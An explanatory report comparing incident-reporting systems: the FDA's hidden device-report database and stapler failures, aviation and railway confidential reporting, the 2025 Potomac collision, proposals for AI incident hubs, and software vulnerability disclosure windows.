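Device makers must normally tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that may involve their products. Hospitals and distributors also file reports, and doctors and patients can volunteer them. The agency receives more than two million reports a year, according to FDA's *MDR Data Files*. They go into MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), a database that has been public since 1999. Before publishing a report, the FDA removes trade secrets, private medical details and the identities of the hospital and the person who reported the event. It leaves in the maker, brand and model, so a hospital that owns the same device can look up how it has failed elsewhere.

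From 1997, the Alternative Summary Reporting programme let device makers ask the FDA to exempt them from filing individual reports about well-known problems with a device. Exempted makers instead sent a spreadsheet of these problems, usually every quarter. Deaths still had to go into MAUDE, with a narrow exception for certain heart valves. The FDA granted 108 of these exemptions, according to the head of its device centre, Shuren, in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*.

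The programme began as a way to save work. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who proposed it, described its origins in Kaiser Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*. After Congress allowed criminal penalties for companies that hid device problems, about 15 reviewers received thousands of reports every month, many of them nearly identical. With a spreadsheet, reviewers could quickly spot a new problem or a sudden rise in an old one.

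That is a sensible reason to summarise reports, but not to keep the summaries from the public. The FDA says the spreadsheets were in a format MAUDE could not accept. Nobody had classified them, and the agency did not argue that companies would stop reporting if the public could see them. Anyone could request the data under FOIA, but they had to know it existed, and an answer could take up to two years. Kessler said the FDA had published the list of exempted devices when the programme started. By 2019 the agency would not give reporters a complete list.

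### What the closed database contained

Kaiser Health News reported in March 2019 that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the closed database since 2016. When the FDA opened the files that June, they held more than six million records, dating from 1999 to April 2019. Kaiser Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents. This is lower than the number of records partly because the files include follow-up reports on the same event, and the journalists counted each report number only once. Their count may be slightly low, since some companies seem to have reused report numbers.

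Blood glucose meters (2.4 million reports) and dental implants (2.1 million) account for almost four-fifths of the 5.7 million. Millions of people use these products, and many of the failures were minor, such as a meter that arrived damaged. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much danger the programme concealed.

The files also included 176 deaths. About two-thirds fell under the heart valve exception, but 59 should have gone into MAUDE. The FDA said its standard practice was to ask the maker about such reports, yet Kaiser Health News found that only eight of the 59 appeared to have been revised in later summaries. Outsiders might have caught some of these errors earlier if the files had been public.

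### Surgical staplers

A surgical stapler cuts tissue and seals it with rows of staples. If it cuts a large blood vessel without sealing it, the patient can bleed to death in minutes. Covidien, one of the two leading makers and now part of Medtronic, used the summary programme. It has said in court records that the FDA invited it to do so in 2001, according to Kaiser Health News. Ethicon, the other leading maker, says it never used the programme.

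| Reports counted | In MAUDE | In the closed database |
|---|---|---|
| Staplers, 2016 | 84 | Nearly 10,000 |
| Staplers and staples, 2011–2018 | About 54,000 | More than 56,000 |

The first row, the comparison that made the news, exaggerates how little the public could see. A later article by Kaiser Health News attributes all 84 reports to Covidien, and companies filed most of their public reports under the code for staples, even when the stapler was probably at fault. The second row covers both codes and uses figures the FDA gave its advisers, as reported in Kaiser Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*, with the public figure worked out by subtraction. Someone who searched only for staplers in 2016 would have found under 1 per cent of the reports, while someone who knew to search for staples as well would have found roughly half.

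Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was helping to remove an appendix in Pittsburgh when the stapler locked. He searched MAUDE, the official database, for similar cases and said that "there was nothing". He then surveyed the directors of 124 training programmes in minimally invasive surgery. Kwazneski, Six and Stahlfeld reported that, of the 44 who answered, 86 per cent had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had, and a quarter said that a malfunction had forced them to change an operation significantly. Surgeons with a bad experience were probably more likely to reply, so these figures may be too high. Even so, the survey gave a better idea of how common failures were than his search of the database had.

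A team at Massachusetts General Hospital got more from the public data. *Mortality Related to Surgical Staplers and Clip Appliers Is Increasing* identified 676 deaths in reports from 1992 to 2016 on staplers, staples and similar clips. Deaths had become more frequent even after the team allowed for changes in the number of operations. The summary programme was not supposed to take deaths out of MAUDE, so the death count is much more reliable than the team's count of 75,415 malfunctions.

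The public data was least reliable for comparing manufacturers. Ethicon's malfunctions went into MAUDE while many of Covidien's did not, so Covidien's products would have looked safer than they were. The two companies had similar results in Kwazneski's survey, where 36 per cent of respondents named Covidien and 30 per cent named Ethicon. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, told Kaiser Health News that a sales representative could print out a competitor's public reports and offer the doctor a different product.

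The exemptions also made comparisons over time misleading. Medtronic's exemption for staples ended in mid-2017. Its public reports of staple problems rose from about 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, according to Kaiser Health News' *FDA Announces Sweeping Plan To Review Safety Of Surgical Staplers*. A reader who didn't know about the exemption could easily have concluded that the staples had become far more dangerous.

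### Who else lacked the data

Few of the people who needed the closed reports knew they existed. Robert Califf, the FDA's deputy commissioner and then commissioner between 2015 and 2017, told Kaiser Health News he had never heard of the programme. The leading device experts at ECRI, a non-profit that advises hospitals on dangerous equipment, had not heard of it either. Matthew Baretich, an engineer who helps several health systems investigate injuries and choose equipment, regularly read the public reports but did not know about the closed ones.

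Government hospitals and foreign regulators were probably in the same position. Kaiser Health News described the closed database as accessible only to the FDA, and it isn't clear that the agency shared the data with anyone else. FOIA would not have stopped the FDA from sending the data to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large network of hospitals. But a federal hospital that had never heard of the programme could not have asked for the data.

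An FDA official, S. Lori Brown, did mention the programme publicly in a 2004 article on staplers in a surgical journal. The article said that makers had reported more than 5,100 stapler malfunctions or injuries through the programme in its first 28 months. Kwazneski still found nothing when he searched MAUDE years later, because the database did not refer users to her article.

It is harder to say what these people would have done with the data. Kwazneski says every surgeon he has worked with has had staplers fail, so the reports might not have changed how surgeons operated. The case is stronger for hospital buyers, because they choose between makers and the public data distorted the comparison. Some might have bought different staplers, or at least stopped treating a short list of public reports as a sign of quality.

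### Whether disclosure caused the reform

Before 2021, the FDA kept surgical staplers in class I, its lowest risk category, alongside tongue depressors. Makers could sell a new model without the agency reviewing it first. The order of events makes it possible to test whether the press investigation changed this.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2017 | Medtronic's exemption for staples ends |
| 31 March 2018 | Last date covered by the FDA's analysis of individual reports |
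| September 2018 | Kaiser Health News starts filing FOIA requests about the exemptions |
| February 2019 | Staplers lose their eligibility for summary reporting |
| 7 March 2019 | Kaiser Health News publishes its investigation |
| 8 March 2019 | The FDA writes to doctors and announces a meeting of advisers |
| 24 April 2019 | The FDA proposes moving internal staplers to class II |
| 30 May 2019 | The advisers unanimously support the change |
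| June 2019 | The FDA ends the summary programme and publishes the files |
| 8 October 2021 | The change to class II takes effect |

The FDA was almost certainly reviewing the reports before the investigation came out, since it could hardly have analysed seven years of them in the day between the investigation and its letter. In the announcement, the FDA described its assessment as ongoing and said it had warned about staplers before. Staplers had also lost the exemption a month earlier. But the journalists had been asking questions for months, so the FDA may have hurried to finish because it knew an article was coming.

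The legal basis for the change also suggests that the FDA did not need the closed reports to make it. The FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2019) relies on more than 41,000 individual reports, 168 recalls and a review of 30 clinical studies. It explains that the evidence for moving a device to another class must be publicly available. The FDA therefore probably could not have used the closed reports to justify stricter rules unless it published them, which it could have done at any time.

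When the advisers met in May, they had the total that included the closed reports. That total may have made them more certain, but the FDA had already proposed the change without it. The FDA's final order, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021), requires makers to submit internal staplers for review before selling them, and to test both how well the staplers work and whether surgeons can use them correctly.

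The press deserves more of the credit for the opening of the database. The FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, called for the release of all the data after the investigation, according to California Healthline. Journalists had also been pressing the agency about breast implants. ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* recounts that an ICIJ investigation seven months before the release had shown implant makers using summary reports for thousands of apparent injuries.

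Most likely, the FDA would have tightened the rules on staplers anyway, perhaps later, but would not have published the old files so soon. It had received stapler summaries since 2001 and left the devices in class I for another 20 years. Jack Mitchell of the National Center for Health Research, a non-profit, told Kaiser Health News he was surprised that the agency hadn't acted long before, since nobody else had the information. Outsiders with the same data might have pushed it to act sooner.

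Publication does not seem to have stopped companies from reporting. The number of device records added to MAUDE rose from 1.3 million in 2019 to 2.9 million in 2025, according to the FDA's files. Reports from Danish pilots, by contrast, fell. The rise in device records is weak evidence about candour, because manufacturers have to report and the number of devices in use has probably grown.

### The missing denominator

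To judge how risky a stapler is, a hospital needs to divide the number of failures by the number of times surgeons used it. The FDA warns that MAUDE reports cannot show how often a device fails, because many failures go unreported, nobody has confirmed that the device caused each reported problem, and the reports do not show how often the device is used. Clinical studies can provide a failure rate because they count operations. In the 30 studies that the FDA reviewed, staplers malfunctioned in 0 to 19.2 per cent of patients, with a median of 1.8 per cent.

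The closed database also made public comparisons between companies misleading, and readers could not allow for this because they didn't know about it. Suppose two companies each sell 100,000 staplers a year, and 1 per cent of each company's fail. One company reports all 1,000 failures publicly, while the other reports 10 publicly and puts 990 in a spreadsheet the public can't see. A hospital that compares the public reports will conclude that the second company's staplers are 100 times safer, and may pay more for them. If there were no registry at all, the hospital would have to ask its surgeons or read the clinical studies, and would probably find no difference.

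Because reports of deaths stayed public while many reports of malfunctions did not, failures also looked rarer but deadlier in the public data than they were. MAUDE had recorded more than 400 deaths since 2011, or roughly one death for every 135 public reports of a malfunction or injury. Including the non-public reports, the ratio was about one death for every 275.

A partly closed registry can therefore mislead people more than having no registry, if they assume the public reports are the complete set. The Massachusetts General team still learned something useful from the same database by choosing to study deaths. The simplest remedy is to publish how many reports are missing and for which products. From 2017 the FDA did roughly this, by requiring companies in the programme to file a public "companion" report giving the number of events in each spreadsheet. California's annual summaries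 of AI incidents could mislead in the same way if officials leave incidents out without saying how many. A de-identified registry that removes names but keeps every report avoids the problem.

Published figures can also be easy to miss. Under a separate exemption for injuries alleged in lawsuits, makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the organs, could attach a spreadsheet of up to 1,175 injuries to a single public injury report. Anyone counting reports would have counted all of these as one injury. The programme that replaced Alternative Summary Reporting covers 87 per cent of device types and also lets companies combine malfunctions, but not deaths or serious injuries, in one public report.

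### Failures of AI-enabled devices

Makers of AI-enabled devices, such as software that looks for signs of a stroke on brain scans, report failures to the FDA by the same route. The agency said it would make MAUDE's data available through a new system, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, in 2026. Most reports on AI devices lack the information needed for the new system to help.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) examined MAUDE reports on AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised from 2010 to 2023. Much of the data was missing, and the rest was often inaccurate, vague or misleading. The most significant risks did not appear at all, including the possibility that a company trained or tested its model on too few patients, or on patients unlike those who now depend on it.

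The design of the reports partly explains this. The FDA's public files have fields for a device's lot number, its expiry date and whether it is for single use, which suit products such as surgical staplers. They have no dedicated field for the software version or training data, so a hospital may be unable to tell whether a report concerns the version it is running.

Individual reports also work poorly for AI because many of its faults show up only as a higher error rate. Suppose the stroke software misses 4 strokes in 100 at the hospital that tested it, but 12 in 100 at a hospital with older scanners. A doctor at the second hospital who notices one missed stroke has no reason to suspect an unusual problem, since the software misses some strokes everywhere. If the doctor reports it, the report will look like any other report of a missed stroke. To find the fault, somebody has to count how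 many scans showed a stroke and how many of those strokes the software caught.

The 2025 study therefore recommends both better reports and ways of monitoring AI that don't depend on people reporting single events. Shuren made a similar argument about devices in general in 2019, calling the continuous analysis of data from routine care the future of device safety. Other countries may know even less about failures of medical AI. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the plan for a review of databases from three countries or regions, raises the concern that many harmful events stay hidden and that details of reported ones are often not public.

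Removing the hospital's identity from each report also hides more useful information when the device uses AI. A surgical stapler that jams in one hospital will probably jam in another, so a surgeon loses little by not knowing where it happened. But whether a stroke model's error will recur at another hospital may depend on the scanners and patients there. A government hospital that buys the same software needs to know whether the first hospital is similar, and the public report may not contain enough information to tell.

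## Anonymised reporting in aviation

For 50 years American pilots have reported their own mistakes to a government office that removes the names and publishes many of the reports. The scheme began because one airline knew about a hazard that another did not. It is the longest-running test of whether de-identified reports help organisations learn from one another.

### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that height was safe. The plane hit a mountaintop in Virginia, and all 92 people aboard died.

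Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountaintop, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* names the airline as United. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the details to other airlines. A TWA crew that had read United's account would have had good reason to question the clearance, so this case passes the test of whether a second organisation would have acted differently.

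The missing channel was only part of the problem, because the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had already heard a general version of the warning. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, found that the FAA had not responded to long-standing concerns about what pilots and controllers were each responsible for after such a clearance.

### How NASA's system works

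The FAA started a reporting programme in May 1975. Within a year it had handed the work to NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to punish pilots. The FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA still pays for NASA's version, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

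Suppose an airline pilot misreads a taxi instruction and crosses a line where she should have stopped, but nobody is hurt. She can report the mistake online or by post. Controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers, drone operators and anyone else with a safety concern can file reports the same way.

Her report gives her some protection. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, it can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

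- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the past five years.
- She sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

Federal rules also bar the FAA from using a report as evidence against the pilot who wrote it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. Honest pilots are therefore protected where they most need encouragement to report, but not where the public would most object to leniency.

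Two analysts, typically former pilots or controllers, screen each report within five working days. They combine reports on the same event, such as a pilot's and a controller's, into one record. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify something. NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, as proof that the report was made in time, and destroys the original report. This protects reporters well, but nobody can ask them further questions afterwards.

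If a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing sign, NASA can send a de-identified alert to whoever can fix it, but it cannot order anyone to act. NASA sends urgent matters as alert bulletins and less urgent ones as "for your information" notices, and it discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly call.

The most useful reports go into a public database. Each entry includes the narrative, the type of aircraft and usually the airport, but only the month and a rough time of day. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify the reports, so an entry is one person's account rather than an investigator's finding.

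### Counting reports and counting accidents

By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and was generally getting over 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846 and issued 36 alerts. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent more than half of that month's reports, and controllers sent 266. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts since 1976, or roughly one for every 280 reports.

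These numbers show that people trust the system enough to use it. They are a poor measure of safety, because reports can rise when flying becomes more dangerous, when more people fly or when staff become more candid. Reports fell by 39 per cent between 2019 and 2020, probably because the pandemic grounded many flights.

The alerts are better evidence, because some recipients describe what they did in response. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport decided to enlarge and move a painted cross that pilots could misread in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern and arranged a correction. In a third case, which NASA also lists as a success, the airport already knew about the problem. In the first two cases, a lesson reached someone who then made a change, which is stronger evidence than most of the reporting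 schemes in other fields have.

NASA also credits the system with contributing to larger reforms, including the 1981 rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. That is plausible, but many other people were working on the same problems. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". American airline flying has become much safer since 1976, but engines, radar, training and collision warnings also improved over that period, so nobody can isolate the effect of the reports.

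### Close calls on the railways

The effects of confidential reporting have been measured better on the railways. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) based its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) on NASA's model and introduced it at different times on different railways, so researchers could compare sites before and after.

A worker reports a close call to an outside body, now NASA, which removes identifying details and sends the report to a review team at the worker's railway. The team, which normally includes union members, managers and FRA inspectors, looks for causes and recommends changes. The railway and the FRA agree not to punish the worker for an eligible event.

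*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed four pilot sites for five years each. Derailments fell by 20 to 41 per cent at three of them. The site with the largest fall provides the best comparison, because the researchers also had figures for another site on the same railway that did not use C3RS.

| Derailments caused by human error, per 100,000 car movements | Before the first changes (3.5 years) | After (4.75 years) | Change |
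|---|---|---|---|
| Site with C3RS | 4.85 | 2.87 | −41 per cent |
| Comparison site | 2.15 | 2.35 | +9 per cent, not statistically significant |

This is the strongest evidence in any of these cases that confidential reporting improved safety. The site had acted on its reports, for example by fitting reflective markers that made the position of a switch easier to see. But its derailment rate started at more than twice the comparison site's, and a site with an unusually bad record often improves anyway. After the fall, its rate was still higher than the comparison site's.

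The result at a second site shows more about why reporting helped. Trains at this site sometimes ran through a switch set the wrong way and damaged it. Crews had sometimes tried to repair the switch themselves without telling a manager, and the next train derailed. Under C3RS, workers could tell the manager straight away without fear of discipline. An analysis that allowed for snowfall found 30 per cent fewer derailments in months when workers reported at least one damaged switch to the system. This comparison is weaker than the first because the months without such reports included nearly four years before the programme began.

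In those cases the manager knew who had damaged the switch. People reported the damage because they were protected from punishment, and anonymity had little to do with it.

Fear of punishment was not always the main obstacle to reporting. At one site, the share of workers willing to report fell from 82 to 62 per cent. Of those unwilling, 55 per cent said that reporting was too much bother, while 29 per cent worried about punishment. At two other sites, the share willing to report rose from about half to 83 per cent.

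A later evaluation is less encouraging. *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) found that participating railways had lower accident rates than others in some cases, but not consistently over time. The evaluation could not separate the effect of C3RS from that of other safety measures. Most railways kept no formal record of whether they had carried out a review team's recommendations, so they could not tell whether the changes had worked.

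Both evaluations mainly concern learning within a single railway, but there is some evidence that railways also learn from one another. One railway turned its close-call reports into training exercises in which workers act out an incident, and other railways adopted the method. But when railways met to share their experience, they talked more about how to run the reporting system than about the hazards they had fixed.

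The big freight railways have also been slow to join. In 2019 no dedicated freight railway took part. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) covers a newer trial at one of the largest carriers, but the evaluation was meant to improve how the trial ran, not to measure accidents.

### The collision near Reagan airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet, operated by PSA Airlines, collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people aboard died. American aviation had several systems designed to detect this kind of danger, and most had recorded it.

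The NTSB's final accident report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a commercial plane and a helicopter near the airport came within about a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Many were probably routine, because pilots there often agreed to keep clear of one another by sight, but the radar data does not show when they had agreed to do so. On 85 of these occasions, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

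| Source | What it held on planes and helicopters near the airport | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports through their airlines | 85 close calls, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines and a shared data programme |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 close calls, January 2011 to August 2023 | The FAA's air traffic arm and the shared programme |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | 90 close calls, March 2013 to March 2024 | The FAA's air traffic arm and the shared programme |
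| NASA's database | 33 close calls, 1988 to 2024 | Anyone |
| FAA risk-detection software | The 15,214 encounters | Mainly the FAA's air traffic arm and the shared programme |
| FAA flight-track data | 348 encounters within 500 feet, January 2018 to February 2025 | The FAA's air traffic arm |
| Army near-miss reports | None, October 2019 to February 2025 | The Army |

Some earlier reports in NASA's public database describe events similar to the collision. One pilot landing on runway 33, which the jet was also approaching when it was hit, said that a helicopter crew had confirmed seeing the plane and then appeared to turn into its path. On the night of the collision, the Army crew also said, twice, that they had the jet in sight. Other reports described helicopters flying too high and one controller handling both helicopters and planes, both of which happened that night.

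The shared programme in the table is Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which pools de-identified data from more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines. The Army was not a participant. Homendy (2026), the NTSB's chair, testified to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the Army did not ask the FAA for data or routinely use what the FAA published. The Army's own reporting systems were nearly empty, even though outsiders could not see its near-miss database. Pilots in the brigade concerned had filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the collision, so keeping reports inside the Army had not been enough to make them report.

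The Army also did not monitor flight data from its helicopters. Defense Department policy required such monitoring, but nobody had funded it. FAA data from the 13 months up to the collision shows that 260 of 523 helicopter flights along that stretch of the river broke the 200-foot height limit at least once. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The NTSB thinks that if the Army had analysed its own flights, it would probably have noticed the pattern and tried to find out why. The military safety privilege does not cover routine height data, so it does not explain any of these failures.

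PSA had better access to safety data because it belonged to ASIAS and reviewed its pilots' reports. But it could not see the FAA's data on how close aircraft came to each other, and the ASIAS data it could see arrived three to six months late. A common warning sign was also misleading. Airliners carry a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision, and Reagan ranked only 114th of 257 airports for how often it did so. But the system does not give these instructions below about 900 feet, and planes landing on runway 33 crossed the helicopter route below that height.

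Officials in the FAA's air traffic arm admitted that they had missed the signs, and they had the least excuse because they could see almost everything in the table. The arm's risk software flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as a near collision. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or removing the helicopter route. They later asked for "hotspot" warnings on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because its charts used hotspots only for hazards on the ground. Members of the group recalled getting little explanation of why the route stayed where it was.

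Limited access to data was only partly to blame. It kept the airline from seeing the best data, and the NTSB concluded that it hindered the search for hazards. The Army could have seen more by asking. But the organisation with the power to move the route already held the data and had heard the proposal, so more sharing would have told it little that was new. The nuclear regulator was in a similar position before Three Mile Island.

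Most helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had been setting off airliners' collision alarms, because the FAA had no process for telling them. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. De-identified reporting could not fill this gap, because a public report with the names removed might have taught that operator that helicopters were causing alarms near the airport, but not that its own were. The NTSB now wants the FAA to notify both parties promptly after such an event. It also wants a public database of close encounters that uses a standard definition, since the first and later counts conflicted, as Price (2026) told the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*.

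### The European repository

European law tries to address some of these gaps by requiring people to report safety events and authorities to share information about them. EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and some others to report listed kinds of safety event within 72 hours. Their employer then normally has 72 hours to tell the national authority. If the employer finds a real or potential risk, it must send a first analysis within 30 days and generally a final one within three months. People can also report other events voluntarily.

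National authorities leave personal details out of their databases and send the records to the European Central Repository, which aviation regulators and accident investigators across the EU can search online. An authority that notices a hazard relevant to another country must pass the information on. Airlines, manufacturers and some others can request data that relates to their own work. Employers may not punish staff for honest mistakes they report, but this protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk.

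The EU releases much less to the public than NASA does. In January 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the Dutch broadcaster RTL, which had sought information related to the downing of flight MH17 over Ukraine. The court held that neither the public nor the media has a right to confidential aviation safety reports in any form, even with the names removed. National authorities and the EU's aviation safety agency publish annual reviews instead.

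The European system therefore shows that a government can close reports to the public almost completely and still require agencies to share them with one another. California's law keeps reports from the public without requiring agencies to share them. The repository's effect on flight safety is as hard to establish as that of NASA's system. The regulation also would not have made the Army report its own near misses, because it covers civil aircraft.

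### Databases and hubs for AI incidents

Nothing in AI yet combines the features of these systems. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, lists more than 1,000 incidents and is free to search. It usually names the companies involved, so an agency about to buy a product can look up how it has failed elsewhere. But the database draws mainly on press reports, so it mostly misses failures that journalists don't hear about. The press would probably not have reported United's near miss in October 1974, and it won't report most near misses with AI.

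MITRE, the American non-profit that removes the names from the data in ASIAS, started a scheme closer to the aviation model in October 2024. Its AI Incident Sharing initiative lets organisations submit incident reports, which MITRE anonymises and passes to trusted members. The initiative grew out of a MITRE catalogue of attacks on AI systems and is mainly meant to help members defend themselves against such attacks, so a benefits office whose chatbot quoted an out-of-date manual might not think to report there. Outsiders also can't easily tell how many incidents the members share or what they do about them.

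Proposals for an official American hub also lean towards security. The Secure AI Act, a 2024 Senate bill, would have created a voluntary database of AI incidents, including near misses, but Congress did not pass it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to circulate warnings about threats among operators of power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure. Neither proposal offers people who report their own mistakes protection from penalties comparable to that given to pilots.

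Trust also depends on who runs the reporting programme. The FAA gave up running its own because pilots would not trust the agency that enforced the rules. The White House's Super Intelligence Force is now building a federal system for AI reports. Its leaders include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court, so an AI company would be right to see the Force as closer to the FAA than to NASA. The standards institute NIST, which does not regulate companies, would be a more suitable host for voluntary reports, but it would need money and staff to screen them as NASA does.

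### Why AI reports are harder to de-identify

Pilots stay anonymous mostly because thousands of crews fly the same models of aircraft into the same large airports. NASA can therefore publish the model and airport without revealing much about who filed a report. Government AI systems are often used by too few agencies to offer the same protection.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60 public bodies use a chatbot to answer questions about benefits. Twelve of them bought the same product, and three of those connected it to a collection of scanned manuals, which caused a fault. A report that mentions only a benefits chatbot could have come from any of the 60, but it teaches them little. Naming the product narrows the possible sources to 12. Mentioning the scanned manuals makes the report useful but narrows them to three. Each of the two agencies that didn't write the report can also rule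 itself out, which leaves it with two suspects, or one if only one of those took its chatbot offline that month.

An agency is harder to identify if it uses a common commercial model, since hundreds of others may run it too. But the report then has to name the supplier, which may recognise its customer from the technical details. An agency that depends on the supplier for support, or wants to keep an awkward contract out of the news, may decide not to report.

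Review teams at very small railways told Multer and colleagues that managers could often use the time of day or the type of job to work out who wrote a report. Some workers therefore left out details, and some may not have reported at all. NASA removed further details, which made some reports too vague to analyse.

Three of the railways' remedies could help with AI. NASA now gives each railway's review team a key that restores some details, mostly about location, while the public version stays vague. A hub for AI could likewise tell other agencies the product and version without publishing them. The FRA is also testing review teams from outside the railway, so that a worker's own manager doesn't read the report. And for events that managers will learn about anyway, the system protects the worker from discipline but doesn't try to hide who they are. An agency with an unusual AI system may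 never be able to report anonymously, but its overseers could still promise not to use an early, honest report against the staff who wrote it.

A fourth remedy, delay, would suit AI badly. NASA holds each railway report for at least 30 days so that managers can't easily connect it with a particular shift, and processing can take up to 90 days. A railway can often tolerate this delay when the hazard is a poorly marked switch, but an agency whose software is wrongly refusing benefits could send out thousands of letters in that time. NASA now warns the railway about urgent hazards separately, usually within five days, before the full report is ready. An AI hub would need a similar early warning process from the start, even though faster warnings make it easier to guess who reported the hazard.

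## Fixed disclosure windows for software and AI flaws

Aviation's reporting schemes remove the names of the people who report, and often lose useful detail in the process. In software security, by contrast, the person who finds a flaw usually wants credit for it. The published report names the product and describes the flaw in full, but it comes out only after a delay that gives the maker time to write a fix.

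In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a security flaw first tells the party that can fix it, then tells the public after an agreed period called the disclosure window. Finders usually announce the window in advance, so the maker can't keep the flaw quiet simply by delaying a fix. A government that finds a flaw may instead keep it secret for years, as the NSA did with the flaw that EternalBlue exploited.

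### From a private report to a public entry

Suppose a researcher finds that a program for reading scanned forms lets an attacker take over the computer it runs on. She reports the flaw privately to the maker, with enough detail to reproduce it and the date she will publish. The maker acknowledges the report, confirms the flaw, works out which versions have it and releases a fix. Then the maker, the researcher or both publish an account of the flaw.

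That account carries a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which everyone uses to refer to that flaw. The Windows flaw behind EternalBlue, for example, is CVE-2017-0144. Without the number, one agency might record a "file-sharing bug" and another a "remote takeover problem" without realising that they had the same flaw. The record goes onto the public CVE list and from there into the National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs.

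When a maker never replies, the researcher can warn it and publish anyway, or ask for help from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre checks the report, decides whether to take the case and tries to reach the maker itself. Its 45-day disclosure window starts with the first attempt at contact, so a maker cannot extend it by ignoring the message. If no affected maker can or will assign a CVE number, CERT/CC assigns one.

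Other makers reply that there is nothing to fix. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, used to publish the details immediately in these cases. It reasoned that if the maker was right, there was no security problem to keep secret. Project Zero (2019) found that makers assessed its reports more carefully as a result.

### How long the windows last

| Whose rule | Normal window | Extra time after a fix | If attackers are already using the flaw |
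|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, with some negotiation | None fixed | Probably sooner |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days, if the fix came in time | 7 days |
| Project Zero, since 13 November 2026 | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | None | 7 days |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 30 days before it gives full technical details | 7 days |

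CERT/CC publishes software flaws after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists, because otherwise researchers often feel they have to go public themselves to force the maker to act. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation, and argues that a shorter period wouldn't realistically help. CERT/CC allows more time when the repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

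Under Project Zero's old "90+30" rule, a software maker had 90 days to fix a flaw. If it did, users had another 30 days to install the fix before Project Zero published the details. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced a simpler rule, under which Project Zero publishes the details on a set day whatever the maker has done.

At least for now, details can come out later under the new rule than under the old one. If a maker releases a fix on day 47, the details come out on day 90 instead of day 77. If the fix comes on day 90, they come out the same day instead of on day 120. Once the window falls to 60 days, users whose fix arrives on day 47 will have 13 days to install it before the details are published.

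The more useful change for agencies came in 2025. Many products contain parts from other companies, so a fix for a chip's software, for example, can sit with the chip maker for months before a phone company builds it into an update. Willis (2025) said Project Zero would try to shorten this delay by announcing each report within about a week. The announcement gives the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. This practice began as a trial, and Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* continues it under the new rule.

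An agency that saw such a notice could ask its supplier what was coming and arrange for staff to be available. Willis argued that the notice would not help attackers, because it leaves out anything that would make the flaw much easier to find. That argument was reasonable in 2025 but is less certain now, because an attacker can have an AI model search the named product for the flaw.

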